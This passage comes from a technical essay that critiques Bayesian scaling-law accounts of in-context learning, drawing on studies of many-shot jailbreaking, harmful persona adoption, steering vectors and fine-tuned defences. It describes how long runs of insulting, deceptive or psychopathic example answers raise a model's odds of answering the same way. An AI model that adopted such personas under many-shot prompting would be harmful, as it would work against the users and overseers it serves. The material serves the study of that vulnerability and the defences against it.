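But a learner with these parameters exceeds the limit that Bayes' rule sets on its total NLL. If a persona with a prior of 1 in 13 always matches, the total over all shots is at most 2.6. The curve with κ = 0.064 gives a total of about 19. An exact Bayesian with that total must have started with a prior below about 1 in 100 million for any persona that always matches. A good fit with a very small κ is therefore evidence against exact updating between these two hypotheses, even though the formula comes from Bayes' rule.

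A more charitable interpretation is that the shots overlap. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that updates explicitly by Bayes' rule and raises each likelihood to an adjustable power. If observations depend on one another even when the hypothesis is fixed, multiplying their likelihoods counts the same evidence repeatedly, and a power below 1 corrects for this. The statements in a persona questionnaire are all about one trait and surely overlap. With κ = 0.064, 128 of them would be worth about eight independent shots.

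This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why κ should be constant. The first shot can't repeat anything, so it should count in full, and later shots should count for less as repetition builds up. Arora and colleagues' law instead applies the same discount to every shot.

### Discounts that change with the number of shots

Bigelow and colleagues do discount each successive shot more heavily. The persona's probability is then a sigmoid in N^(1−α) instead of N, and it can also appear to change suddenly when plotted against the logarithm of N.

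Some evidence from synthetic tasks suggests that efficiency does fall. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares how efficiently transformers and a Bayes-optimal predictor reach a given level of performance. The transformers were nearly as efficient as the optimal predictor at the lowest 30 per cent of the performance levels they reached, but they fell behind with many examples, a pattern that a constant κ cannot describe.

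Forgetting is another possibility. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, asked models to track quantities such as the probabilities of dice rolls while the true values shifted over time. The updates resembled Bayesian ones, but a filter that gives older evidence exponentially less weight described them better, with a discount factor γ that was below 1 and differed between models. Some forgetting is sensible when the true values can change. In a persona prompt they don't, and forgetting would limit the total weight of the evidence. With γ = 0.9, any number of equally informative shots would count for no more than ten undiscounted ones.

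The table compares these three ways of counting evidence. Each learner starts with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and reaches a persona probability of 50 per cent at ten shots.

| How the evidence counts | 5 shots | 20 shots | 40 shots | NLL of the persona at 40 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every shot equally (constant κ) | 3.1% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.000000001 |
| In proportion to N^0.5 | 11.7% | 94.6% | 99.9% | 0.001 |
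| Forgetting, γ = 0.9 | 7.1% | 91.8% | 97.2% | 0.029 |

Forgetting leaves a ceiling below 100 per cent, which would be easy to mistake for the effect of a slightly inconsistent persona, one with a lower P⁺. Reordering the shots would help to distinguish the two. If a prompt contains shots of both characters, forgetting gives more weight to whichever character came last, whereas with a constant κ the order doesn't matter.

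At 40 shots, the other two learners differ by a factor of a million in NLL but by only 0.1 percentage points in probability. Arora and colleagues' scores use probabilities, so they would barely separate the two. Fitting the logarithm of the NLL would give the tail much more weight and would also show whether the fitted P⁺ is high enough to allow the very low NLLs in Anil and colleagues' persona plots.

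## What fine-tuning changes: prior, likelihood or neither

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. It is a good test of whether the fitted parameters measure what their names suggest. If the examples all show a well-behaved assistant, a Bayesian model should assign a lower prior to a badly behaved one. Its predictions of what a badly behaved assistant would say should not change, nor should the amount that one shot reveals about the speaker. In the Bayesian scaling law, ρ⁺ should therefore fall while P⁺, P⁻ and κ stay the same. In the published experiments, the prior usually does fall, but other parameters tend to change too, and the power-law intercept C is a poor proxy for a prior.

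### A higher intercept and the same exponent

Anil and colleagues measured many-shot curves at several points during the two usual stages of post-training. In supervised learning, the model imitates sample answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The NLL of insulting replies rose during both stages, and the NLL of deceptive answers rose during RL. On log-log axes the lines moved up without becoming flatter: C rose, α did not fall, and the floor K showed no significant change. (One figure caption says that the intercept fell, but the text and the plots show NLL rising.)

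Anil and colleagues interpret C as a measure of how likely the behaviour is with no shots. If so, training lowered the prior but did not change the speed of learning.

These curves are for long answers, though, which makes a change in the exponent hard to detect. The labelled NLL range for deception runs only from 510 to 570. As an invented example, suppose the NLL falls from 550 at one shot to 515 at 32, an exponent of 0.019. If training adds 20 to every NLL, the exponent becomes 0.018. If training instead multiplies every NLL by 1.036, the exponent stays at 0.019, but the two resulting curves differ by only about 1 at 32 shots, which is too little to see by eye.

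There is also a limit to how much of the rise a prior can explain. If only the demonstrated persona would give a certain insult, then

NLL of the insult = −ln p(persona | shots) + NLL of the insult when the persona is speaking.

The prior affects only the first term. Claude 2.0 insulted the user about half the time after eight shots, so from then on the first term is at most about 0.7. Yet the labelled NLL range for insults during RL runs from 100 to 160, and Anil and colleagues call the rise in the intercept dramatic. If the lines stay parallel beyond eight shots, nearly all of that rise must come from the second term. By this calculation, which is not theirs, training mostly changed the likelihood, meaning how the model would word an insult.

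### Training on many-shot prompts

Anil and colleagues also tried to train the vulnerability away. They built a supervised dataset of prompts with one to ten shots, some benign and some harmful, in which the final answer was always benign. When they tested the model with up to 30 shots, the intercept for harmful answers had risen again, and the exponent had hardly changed. RL on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, with many-shot prompts in place of the usual harmlessness prompts, gave the same result. Devoting up to half of the training prompts to many-shot examples made no qualitative difference.

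The slope of the curve for benign answers, by contrast, was about zero after enough supervised training, so further shots of good behaviour no longer made a good answer more likely. A change of prior predicts this asymmetry. If the model is already almost certain that a well-behaved assistant is speaking, more evidence of this can hardly raise that certainty, while evidence for the other character can still lower it. During RL, however, the NLL of benign answers rose. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model's style had drifted away from the reference answers, which would again be a change in wording.

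However, besides lowering a prior, this training data shows the model that a run of bad answers ends in a good one. A Bayesian learner with enough of this data should add that pattern to its hypotheses, and bad shots would then stop predicting a bad answer. The unchanged slope suggests that the model did not learn the pattern, or did not extend it beyond the ten shots it had seen in training.

### Toy models with known tasks

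Arora and colleagues pretrained their small transformers on text from five sources, fine-tuned them on text from only one of the five, and refitted the Bayesian law. The fitted prior stayed roughly the same until the amount of fine-tuning passed a threshold, then shifted abruptly to the fine-tuning source. Larger networks needed more data to reach the threshold.

Fine-tuning also lowered the per-example probabilities for the four other sources, even when the prompt demonstrated those sources. According to the paper's text, this happened after about the same amount of fine-tuning in networks of every size, so in the larger ones the prior changed more slowly than the likelihoods, although a caption describes the suppression as slower in larger networks. The introduction gives a simpler account, in which small amounts of post-training change the prior but not the model's knowledge of each task.

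Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was more disruptive. Arora and colleagues found that it lowered the per-example probabilities of all five sources, including the favoured one. DPO trains on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, and rewards the model for raising the ratio of the preferred text's probability to the rejected text's. This ratio can rise even when the preferred text becomes less likely. For example, if the preferred text's probability halves while the rejected text's falls a hundredfold, the ratio rises 50-fold.

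Every scaling law fitted worse as training went on. The Bayesian law's average error rose from 0.054 after 50 examples of DPO to 0.119 after 5,000, and from 0.034 to 0.111 with supervised fine-tuning. The plain power law fitted about as badly as the Bayesian law in both cases. These averages are calculated from the published errors for individual networks. Part of the increase may come from the error measure, which divides by a mean probability that training had pushed down. But if the curve no longer has the shape the law assumes, the law's fitted prior is hard to interpret.

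Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, separated the effects of training data and objective more cleanly. Their small transformers predicted a 0 or 1 label for each of 16 ordered inputs. In a quarter of the training sequences, the label was 1 only inside an interval; the rest used simpler rules with a single threshold. The researchers then trained the transformers for another 20,000 steps, with or without the interval sequences, using either the usual log score or a reward equal to the probability placed on the correct label.

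Removing the interval sequences lowered the networks' implied prior for interval rules from 0.25 to about 4 in 100 million. The networks then responded to evidence almost exactly as a Bayesian with that prior would. The reward objective did not change the prior, but it multiplied the log-odds of the predictions by eight to ten, making them far more extreme. Fine-tuning could therefore change these networks' prior and nothing else, provided that only the data changed.

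The second result is that the intercept alone is not a reliable guide to the prior. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 1 per cent, or log-odds of −4.6. Multiplying the log-odds by eight raises the answer's NLL from 4.6 to 36.8, but doesn't move the crossover point, where the log-odds are zero. Someone who saw only the early part of the curve would conclude that the prior had collapsed.

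Anil and colleagues tested whether overconfidence explains why RL raised the intercept. They recomputed Claude 2.0's insult curve at six softmax temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. The temperature T divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 makes predictions less extreme. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the intercept by much less than RL had raised it. Temperatures above 1.9 would not have done better, because the NLL of a fixed text is a convex function of 1/T and so has a single minimum. Overconfidence is therefore not the main reason for the rise.

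Li and colleagues' clean result did not hold in large language models. They tested 14 checkpoints, taken from three model families after successive stages of post-training. With three anomalous inputs in the prompt, the models shifted towards the interval rule only 9 to 43 per cent as much as the Bayesian reference did. Any Bayesian with a prior of at least 0.005 would have shifted by more than 80 per cent. No prior reproduced the models' curves, and no stage of post-training changed the shape of their response.

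### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues made the most direct comparison on persona questionnaires. They fitted the Bayesian law to Llama 3.1 8B before (base) and after (instruct) post-training. The instruct version had lower fitted priors for the three unpleasant personas and for the harmful answers in HarmBench. In both versions, the posterior for these behaviours approached 1 as shots accumulated. They take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them.

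The other fitted parameters in their appendix do not support such a clean division.

| Dataset | κ, base | κ, instruct | Ceiling P⁺, base | Ceiling P⁺, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

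The fit includes answers that match the trait and answers that reject it, so the ranges cover both. On all three personas, κ fell by more than half and the ceiling rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. On HarmBench the ceiling fell by more than half, so even with all its probability on the harmful persona, the model would give the demonstrated opening less often than before. This is a change in likelihood, the kind of change safety training would ideally produce.

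The base model's low ceilings also make its persona priors hard to interpret. A ceiling of 0.6 on a yes/no question is only slightly better than guessing. A saturated posterior would then put all its weight on a psychopath persona that gives the psychopath's answer only 60% of the time. The base model may instead have failed to pick up the pattern, and Arora and colleagues report that its performance also deteriorated in long prompts.

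Because chance and the ceiling are so close together, very different priors can produce similar curves. In an invented example, personas with priors of 50 and 10 per cent both start at 50 per cent matching answers and end at 60. With suitable values of P⁻ and κ, their curves never differ by much more than one percentage point. The lower priors in the instruct version may be real, but this comparison is weak evidence for them.

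### How many extra shots a lower prior costs

If C measured a prior, raising C should have the same effect on the number of shots needed as lowering a prior. Anil and colleagues note that a unit increase in the intercept requires exponentially more shots. If the intercept is ln C, adding 1 to it multiplies the number of shots by e^(1/α), which is 1.8 when α is 1.7 and about 270,000 when α is 0.08. In the two-persona model, a lower prior only adds a fixed number of shots.

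The table shows the same change in several models with invented parameters. In each model, training lowers the zero-shot probability of a matching answer from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

| Model | Shots to reach 50%, before → after | Shots to reach 99.9%, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Two personas, each shot doubles the odds | 6.6 → 10.0 | 16.6 → 19.9 |
| Two personas, log-odds grow as √N | 21 → 48 | 133 → 191 |
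| Beta prior, lower a | 98.0 → 98.9 | 98,900 → 98,901 |
| Beta prior, higher b | 98 → 998 | 98,900 → 998,000 |
| Bounded power law, higher C | 25 → 36 | 2,760 → 3,620 |

In the first row, the lower prior adds 3.3 shots to the number needed to reach either target. In the last row, where α is 1.5 and n_c is 10, it adds 11 shots for one target and about 860 for the other. Under a plain power law without a floor, the lower prior multiplies the number of shots needed by exactly (C'/C)^(1/α), where C' is the new intercept. Under the bounded law, it multiplies n + n_c by that factor.

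The Beta model can behave either way, because its prior is equivalent to having seen a imaginary matches and b imaginary mismatches. Training can lower the starting probability by removing imaginary matches, which takes less than one extra shot to offset here, or by adding imaginary mismatches, which requires about ten times as many shots. Both change the prior and lower the starting probability equally, so the probability with no shots gives almost no indication of how long the change will last. Only adding mismatches raises the tail of the curve and C.

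The second row follows Bigelow and colleagues' assumption that each additional shot counts for less. *Belief or Circuitry?*, a 2026 study of how models learn graphs from examples, uses the same kind of model, and *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives its crossover point as

N* = (−L₀/γ)^(1/(1−α)),

where L₀ is the prior log-odds and γ the strength of the evidence. A lower prior adds a fixed amount to N^(1−α) instead of to N. The extra cost in the table grows from 27 to 58 shots, while the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.4, so the effect is neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative. Steering, another way of moving a prior, also shifts Bigelow and colleagues' curves sideways.

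The published fine-tuning curves show the multiplicative pattern. In the earlier deception example, multiplying the NLL by 1.036 multiplies the number of shots needed by 6.6. Anil and colleagues' lines stay roughly parallel on log-log axes, whereas a fixed number of extra shots would make them converge, because it matters less as n grows. This pattern counts against reading C as the prior of one persona competing with a default.

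It is weaker evidence against the two-persona model itself, because much of the rise seems to come from wording, and the plots extend only to about 32 shots. Anil and colleagues published no curves for persona questionnaires during fine-tuning. Those curves would test the idea much better, because a yes/no answer leaves no room for changes in wording.

### Whether training can flatten the slope

Training can change in-context learning curves on ordinary tasks. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that both supervised training and RL on sample functions lowered models' errors at every number of examples and moved them towards those of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method for estimating functions. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how far models rely on general word frequencies when predicting a word. Twelve of 13 models with extra training in reasoning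 or mathematics relied on them 2.5 to 79 per cent less after about 250 tokens of text. Word frequencies are a prior over words, not personas, but the result suggests that post-training can alter how quickly context displaces a prior.

Ackerman and Panickssery used fine-tuning to flatten or reverse the slope for most of the unwanted behaviours they tested, which Anil and colleagues did not achieve. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot prompts that ended in an appropriate answer. For insulting replies, the slope of log NLL went from −0.013 to 0.001, with a confidence interval of ±0.001. On two sets of harmful requests the slope became positive, at 0.002 and 0.010, and on a third it remained negative, at −0.011. The model could still learn from its prompt, and did essentially as well as before on an artificial task that required labelling strings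 of ones and zeros from up to 64 examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference mainly to the more varied formats in their training data. Prompt length may also matter. Their many-shot training prompts contained 8 to 65 shots, and they tested with at most 48. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so their curves extended well beyond the training lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might change in prompts longer than their model could hold.

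A very low prior could produce a flat line over 48 shots even if the model still updates on each shot. Suppose the default character gives the unwanted answer 0.1 per cent of the time, the persona's prior log-odds are −20, and each shot adds 0.2. The NLL of the unwanted answer then falls only from 6.91 to 6.88 over 48 shots, although the persona becomes more likely than the default character after 100.

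A lower prior cannot explain a positive slope. Under Bayes' rule, shots that favour the persona can't make it less probable, however low its prior. A slope of 0.010 means that more bad examples made a bad answer less likely, which is what we would expect if the model had learned that such prompts end in a good answer. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training can change what a model infers from the shots, as well as its prior.

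Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, compared two other trained defences on the same Llama model. The share of harmful answers was 63.5 per cent without a defence, and 28.0 and 25.0 per cent with the two defences. They label these as results at 32 shots, though their text elsewhere gives the undefended figure for 64. Either way, with only one point per defence, we can't tell a change in intercept from a change in slope. The fall from 63.5 to 28.0 per cent divides the odds by 4.5, which could come from prior odds 4.5 times lower or from each of 32 shots adding 0.047 less to the log-odds.

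## Steering and internal representations as a test of the fitted prior

Fine-tuning often changes several fitted parameters at once, so it is an imprecise way to test whether one of them is a prior. Steering is more precise because it adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the model's internal activations without changing the weights or the prompt. If a model has something like a belief about which persona it is playing, and the vector changes that belief, steering should shift the log-odds by the same amount whether the prompt contains two shots or a hundred. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on persona questionnaires. The prediction holds well within a limited range of steering strengths, but their account of how shots add up is less certain.

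### The steering experiment

To make a vector for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues ran the model on questionnaire items that ended in the persona's answer and on items that ended in the opposite answer. They averaged the last-token activations for each set and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding m times the resulting vector pushes the model towards the persona when m is positive and away from it when m is negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector worked best at layer 12 and had no clear effect at most other layers.

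The main experiments covered five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each one they measured the average probability of the persona-matching answer at 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 shots, and at 33 values of m between −10 and 10. They then fitted 29 of those values of m, which gives 725 averages per persona and model, with a formula that has only four free parameters:

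log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The probability of a matching answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), so positive log-odds mean a probability above 50 per cent. (The signs vary between equations in the paper; this is the standard form.)

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | log-odds with no shots and no steering |
| a | log-odds added by one unit of steering |
| γ | log-odds added by the first shot |
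| α | how quickly later shots lose value |

If α is 0, every shot adds γ. If α is 0.5, the second shot adds 0.41γ and the hundredth only 0.05γ.

### Why steering counts as a change of prior

The argument starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. The further the activations lie along the persona's direction, the higher the log-odds a simple classifier would give the persona. Adding m times that direction therefore raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, a·m, regardless of the prompt. Because this shift does not depend on the shots, it acts as a change to the prior in Bayes' rule.

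This is partly a matter of labelling. Bigelow and colleagues equate the persona's probability with that of a matching answer, so b is the model's starting behaviour on the log-odds scale, and any constant shift in the log-odds of matching answers would count as a new prior. The design does rule out the trivial explanation that the vector merely makes the model say Yes more often, because half the matching answers are No and such a vector would have no net effect.

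The testable claim is that steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount however many shots the model sees. Steering might instead change how strongly the model responds to each shot. Suppose, for illustration, that γ = 1 and α = 0.5. A change of prior that adds 2 to the log-odds at four shots also adds 2 at a hundred, whereas doubling γ adds 2 at four shots and 10 at a hundred. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a single γ and a single α to all steering strengths, and the good fit suggests that the shift is roughly constant. A stricter test would let γ vary with steering strength, but they do not report one.

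The test is also weakest after many shots, where the two possibilities differ most. The probability is already close to 1 by then, so even a large departure from a constant shift could be very hard to detect.

### The crossover point

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point at each steering strength:

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If a·m + b is positive, the persona is ahead before any shots, so there is no crossover. Otherwise, because of the exponent 1/(1−α), equal steps in steering change N* by different amounts. The table uses invented values of α = 0.5, γ = 1, b = −5 and a = 2.

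| Steering (m) | Log-odds with no shots | N* |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −9 | 81 |
| −1 | −7 | 49 |
| 0 | −5 | 25 |
| 1 | −3 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |

Starting from the unsteered state, steering one unit away from the persona adds 24 shots to the number needed for the model to favour the persona, and the next unit adds 32. At 30 shots, the unsteered model favours the persona and the model steered to −1 does not. Bigelow and colleagues point out that this could matter for safety, since a small change in either the prompt or the activations can sharply change a model's behaviour when it is close to the boundary between favouring the persona and not.

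### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues checked the formula by cross-validation. They left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the data from the rest and used it to predict the measurements at the omitted strengths. The table gives the correlations between the predicted and measured values.

| Model and task | Behaviour | N* |
|---|---|---|
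| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 0.98 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits it already tends towards | 0.87 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | not given |

These correlations are impressive for a formula with four parameters, and the prediction of N* is useful in itself. But the steering strengths between −1 and 1 are only 0.1 apart, so interpolating between neighbouring strengths would also produce high correlations. The correlations also do not test predictions for longer prompts, because every prompt length appears in the data used for fitting.

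A high correlation can also hide large errors in the predicted probabilities. If the true probabilities are 2 per cent in half the cases and 98 per cent in the other half, a model that predicts 10 and 90 per cent has a correlation of 1, but it overestimates the NLL in the high-probability cases by a factor of five. The lower correlation for traits such as an interest in science may partly reflect a narrower range of behaviour, because those traits start out with a high probability.

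The formula fails under strong steering. It predicts that the probability keeps approaching 0 or 100 per cent as m grows, but the measured probability drifted back to 50 per cent, even in prompts with many shots. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that large vectors push the activations outside the region where the linear picture applies. They restrict their main claims to strengths where the response is orderly, up to 3 for the three "dark" personas and 1.5 for the two nihilist ones. The prior interpretation describes the vector's effect well within these ranges, but not in general.

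Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. The model may represent personas non-linearly, or this method of building vectors may just have failed. Vectors built from many-shot prompts also had a weaker effect than vectors built from a single question when both were scaled to the same length. This is surprising if both capture the same belief, and Bigelow and colleagues do not explain it.

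Narcissism needed more shots than the other personas and responded less to weak steering, which suggests that the model has a weaker signal for it. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' fits to the same model, in which narcissism had the smallest κ of the three personas they tested.

The formula fits averages over 100 random prompts better than it fits the raw data. Bigelow and colleagues compare this to crowds, whose average judgement can be close to optimal even when individual judgements are not. However, averaging over prompts also flattens the curve, which could account for part of the fitted α.

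### Where the discount on evidence comes from

Bigelow and colleagues added the sublinear term to make the formula agree with measured power laws. The term did not come from Bayes' rule, so a good fit cannot count as a successful prediction of Bayes' rule on this point.

The correction comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, where N means something else. They trained small transformers on mixtures of tasks, such as guessing the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. Depending on the number of tasks and the length of training, a network either memorised the training tasks and chose among them, or behaved as if any task of the same general kind might come up. Each strategy is Bayesian, but with a different prior. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a contest between the two:

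log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising strategy's advantage in loss, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. The sublinear term comes from assuming that training loss falls as a power law with the amount of data. With three fitted parameters, the formula's predictions had correlations of at least 0.98 with the networks' position between the two strategies in all three types of task.

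That success concerns training, in which an optimiser changes the weights a little at each step and may well extract less from each new batch. The weights do not change while a model reads a prompt. The same formula could still describe both processes, but the training results do not show that it does. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and they include sublinear efficiency among theirs. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it means that the word "Bayesian" rules out less, since a learner that underuses its data can still qualify.

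The derivation for prompts has a further problem. Bigelow and colleagues add up the model's NLLs on successive shots, assume that each is proportional to n^(−α), and obtain a total that grows as N^(1−α). They then use this total as the measure of evidence for the persona. For an exact Bayesian, the two quantities match only at first. Take the earlier example in which a persona starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 and each shot doubles them:

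| Shots | Evidence for the persona | Sum of the learner's NLLs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 27.7 | 6.9 |

Once the learner expects the persona's answers, each new shot adds almost nothing to its total NLL but is still as strong evidence against the default character as before. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, slow growth in the total after the crossover is little reason to think the evidence also grows slowly.

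### The formula does not produce a power law

The resulting formula does not give a power law in NLL, although the discount was meant to reconcile Bayes' rule with the power law. The NLL eventually falls as exp(−γN^(1−α)), faster than any power law, as it does with Wolf and colleagues' version of the discount. The table again uses α = 0.5, γ = 1 and b = −5, without steering, and compares the formula with a power law of exponent 0.5 that has the same value at 100 shots.

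| Shots | Log-odds | NLL from the formula | NLL from the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 128 | 6.3 | 0.0018 | 0.0059 |
| 400 | 15 | 0.0000003 | 0.0034 |

Between 100 and 400 shots, the NLL falls by half under the power law but by a factor of more than 20,000 under the formula, so the derivation ends with a different curve from the one it assumes.

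The conflict would barely show in the published fits, because at 128 shots, the longest prompt tested, the two curves in the example give probabilities of 99.8 and 99.4 per cent. Plotting NLL on log-log axes would separate them much better. Anil and colleagues' persona curves seem to become straight on such plots, which favours the power law, though they come from different models. The formula can still describe when a persona takes over, but it does not explain the power law.

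### Overlapping shots or forgetting

Evidence may still grow sublinearly for a good reason, such as overlap between questionnaire statements, but the simplest model of overlap gives the wrong curve. If every pair of shots has the same correlation r, a standard formula for averages implies that N shots provide as much evidence as N/(1 + (N−1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.05, 128 shots count as about 17 independent ones, and no number of shots counts as more than 20. The evidence therefore levels off, whereas N^(1−α) grows without limit. Because the experiment draws its shots in random order, there is no reason to expect distant shots to overlap less than neighbouring ones.

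Overlap between shots can produce the N^(1−α) curve if a shot counts only when it covers a new topic and some topics are much more common than others. Under the Pitman–Yor process described earlier, the number of topics seen grows roughly as n^δ, which matches the curve when δ = 1 − α. The fitted α would then measure how unevenly the questionnaire covers its topics, and making the statements more varied should change it. Bigelow and colleagues do not report such a test.

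Forgetting is the other candidate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models a sequence of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75 to 25 per cent halfway through. An estimate that slightly reduced the weight of every earlier flip at each step matched the models' predictions, almost perfectly in some cases, while a standard Bayesian estimate, which weights all flips equally, did not. Zhang and colleagues found forgetting in all six of their models, and it was faster in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models.

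Both studies fitted the forgetting rate to sequences that changed in the middle. A model that discards earlier evidence when it detects a change would appear to forget in such a test, even if it forgot nothing in a prompt without changes, such as a persona questionnaire. The fitted rates may therefore not apply to persona questionnaires.

Forgetting at a constant rate also limits the total evidence, but slower forgetting would fit. If a shot k places back has weight k^(−α), the weights of N shots add up to roughly N^(1−α)/(1−α). Discounting later arrivals, so that the n-th shot has weight n^(−α), gives the same total but distributes it differently. With 20 shots and α = 0.5, this discount puts 66 per cent of the weight on the first ten shots, while forgetting puts 66 per cent on the last ten. The test suggested earlier for forgetting, reordering prompts that contain shots of both characters,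 would also distinguish these two rules.

Gupta and colleagues also provide independent support for treating the starting point and the updates separately. Every model they tested began with a bias towards heads, and they attribute most deviations from Bayesian predictions to such poor priors rather than to faulty updating. Base models generally kept giving heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent even when told in words that the coin was biased. Three example flips noticeably improved their predictions, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's true bias.

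### Persona directions inside the model

Steering shows that a direction in the activations can influence the answers. If that direction represents a belief, adding shots without steering should also move the activations along it. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for this movement in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, first by training small transformers on tasks such as predicting rolls of one of three biased dice, where the exact posterior is known. Each die had its own average activation pattern, or task vector. As the rolls accumulated, the network's activations behaved like a weighted mixture of the three vectors, and the weights closely followed the posterior.

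They also replaced the weights with ones they chose, and the network's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice. The KL divergence between the predictions and that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03. For these small networks, this directly supports the mechanism claim, that the network represents something close to a posterior and uses it.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Yan and colleagues built vectors for psychopathy, agreeableness and an interest in science. The prompts listed first-person statements by one persona and asked for another. The average weights for psychopathy are below, and the last row gives the share of the variation in the activations that the three vectors explain.

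| Statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Share of variation explained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The weight rises steadily, as a posterior would. But the method fixes the weight at 0.33 with no statements. The persona vectors come from other prompts with 128 statements, so a weight near 1 at that length mainly shows that different samples of psychopathic statements produce similar activations. At intermediate lengths, the vectors describe only a small part of what changes inside the model. With 16 statements, 84 per cent of the variation is unrelated to them.

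Yan and colleagues repeated the measurement in the yes/no format with five personas. The weight on the demonstrated persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 and correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the model's answers. Both quantities rise with the number of shots, so a high correlation is not very surprising. They acknowledge that the evidence for large models is observational, because they have not yet steered a pretrained model along these persona vectors.

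Their most informative result for the Bayesian question, which they present as supporting evidence, comes from prompts of 32 statements that mixed psychopathy with an interest in science. The weight on psychopathy rose almost in a straight line with its share of the statements. A Bayesian who thinks that exactly one of the two personas is speaking would not respond like that. If each statement doubled the odds of its own persona, 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones would give odds of about 65,000 to 1 for psychopathy, whereas a straight line puts the weight only about three-quarters of the way up. An attention head that averages the statements would produce a straight line. The result would also be consistent with a Bayesian who estimates the blend of traits in a single speaker, but that is a different model from the one with two competing characters.

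### Copying circuits and hidden graphs

A simpler mechanism than belief may explain some of these experiments. The dispute has focused on a task that Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. They placed 16 unrelated words on a hidden four-by-four grid, gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of words visited on a random walk, and measured how much probability the model assigned to valid next words. After about 1,000 words, that probability was close to 90 per cent. By then, the model's activations for the 16 words had formed a similar grid. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had inferred the structure and was using it.

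Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model doesn't need a map. An induction circuit consists of two types of attention head that together copy earlier sequences. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words on a walk are always neighbours, so this copying always gives a valid step. Switching off the 32 heads most involved in the copying step cut accuracy from about 90 to 40 per cent, and switching off the 32 that attend to the previous word cut it to 30. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85.

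The grid pattern could be a side effect of attention heads that mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. Arditi started with 16 random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and recovered a clear grid after one step. This does not explain why the pattern appears so late in the real model, where these heads are active from the beginning.

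Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, found that the grid-like pattern contributes to the model's accuracy. Removing the three-dimensional part of the activations that contained it lowered accuracy from 89 to 70 per cent, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Switching off 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the pattern as well lowered it to 20, barely above the 19 per cent expected by chance. Most of the performance therefore depends on the copying heads, and the grid-like pattern seems to be part of how they contribute.

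*Belief or Circuitry?* applied Bigelow and colleagues' sigmoid to this task, using prompts that interleaved walks on the grid with walks on a ring of 16 words. It let the prior depend on the complexity of each graph:

b = b₀ − λ × (number of edges × 4 bits).

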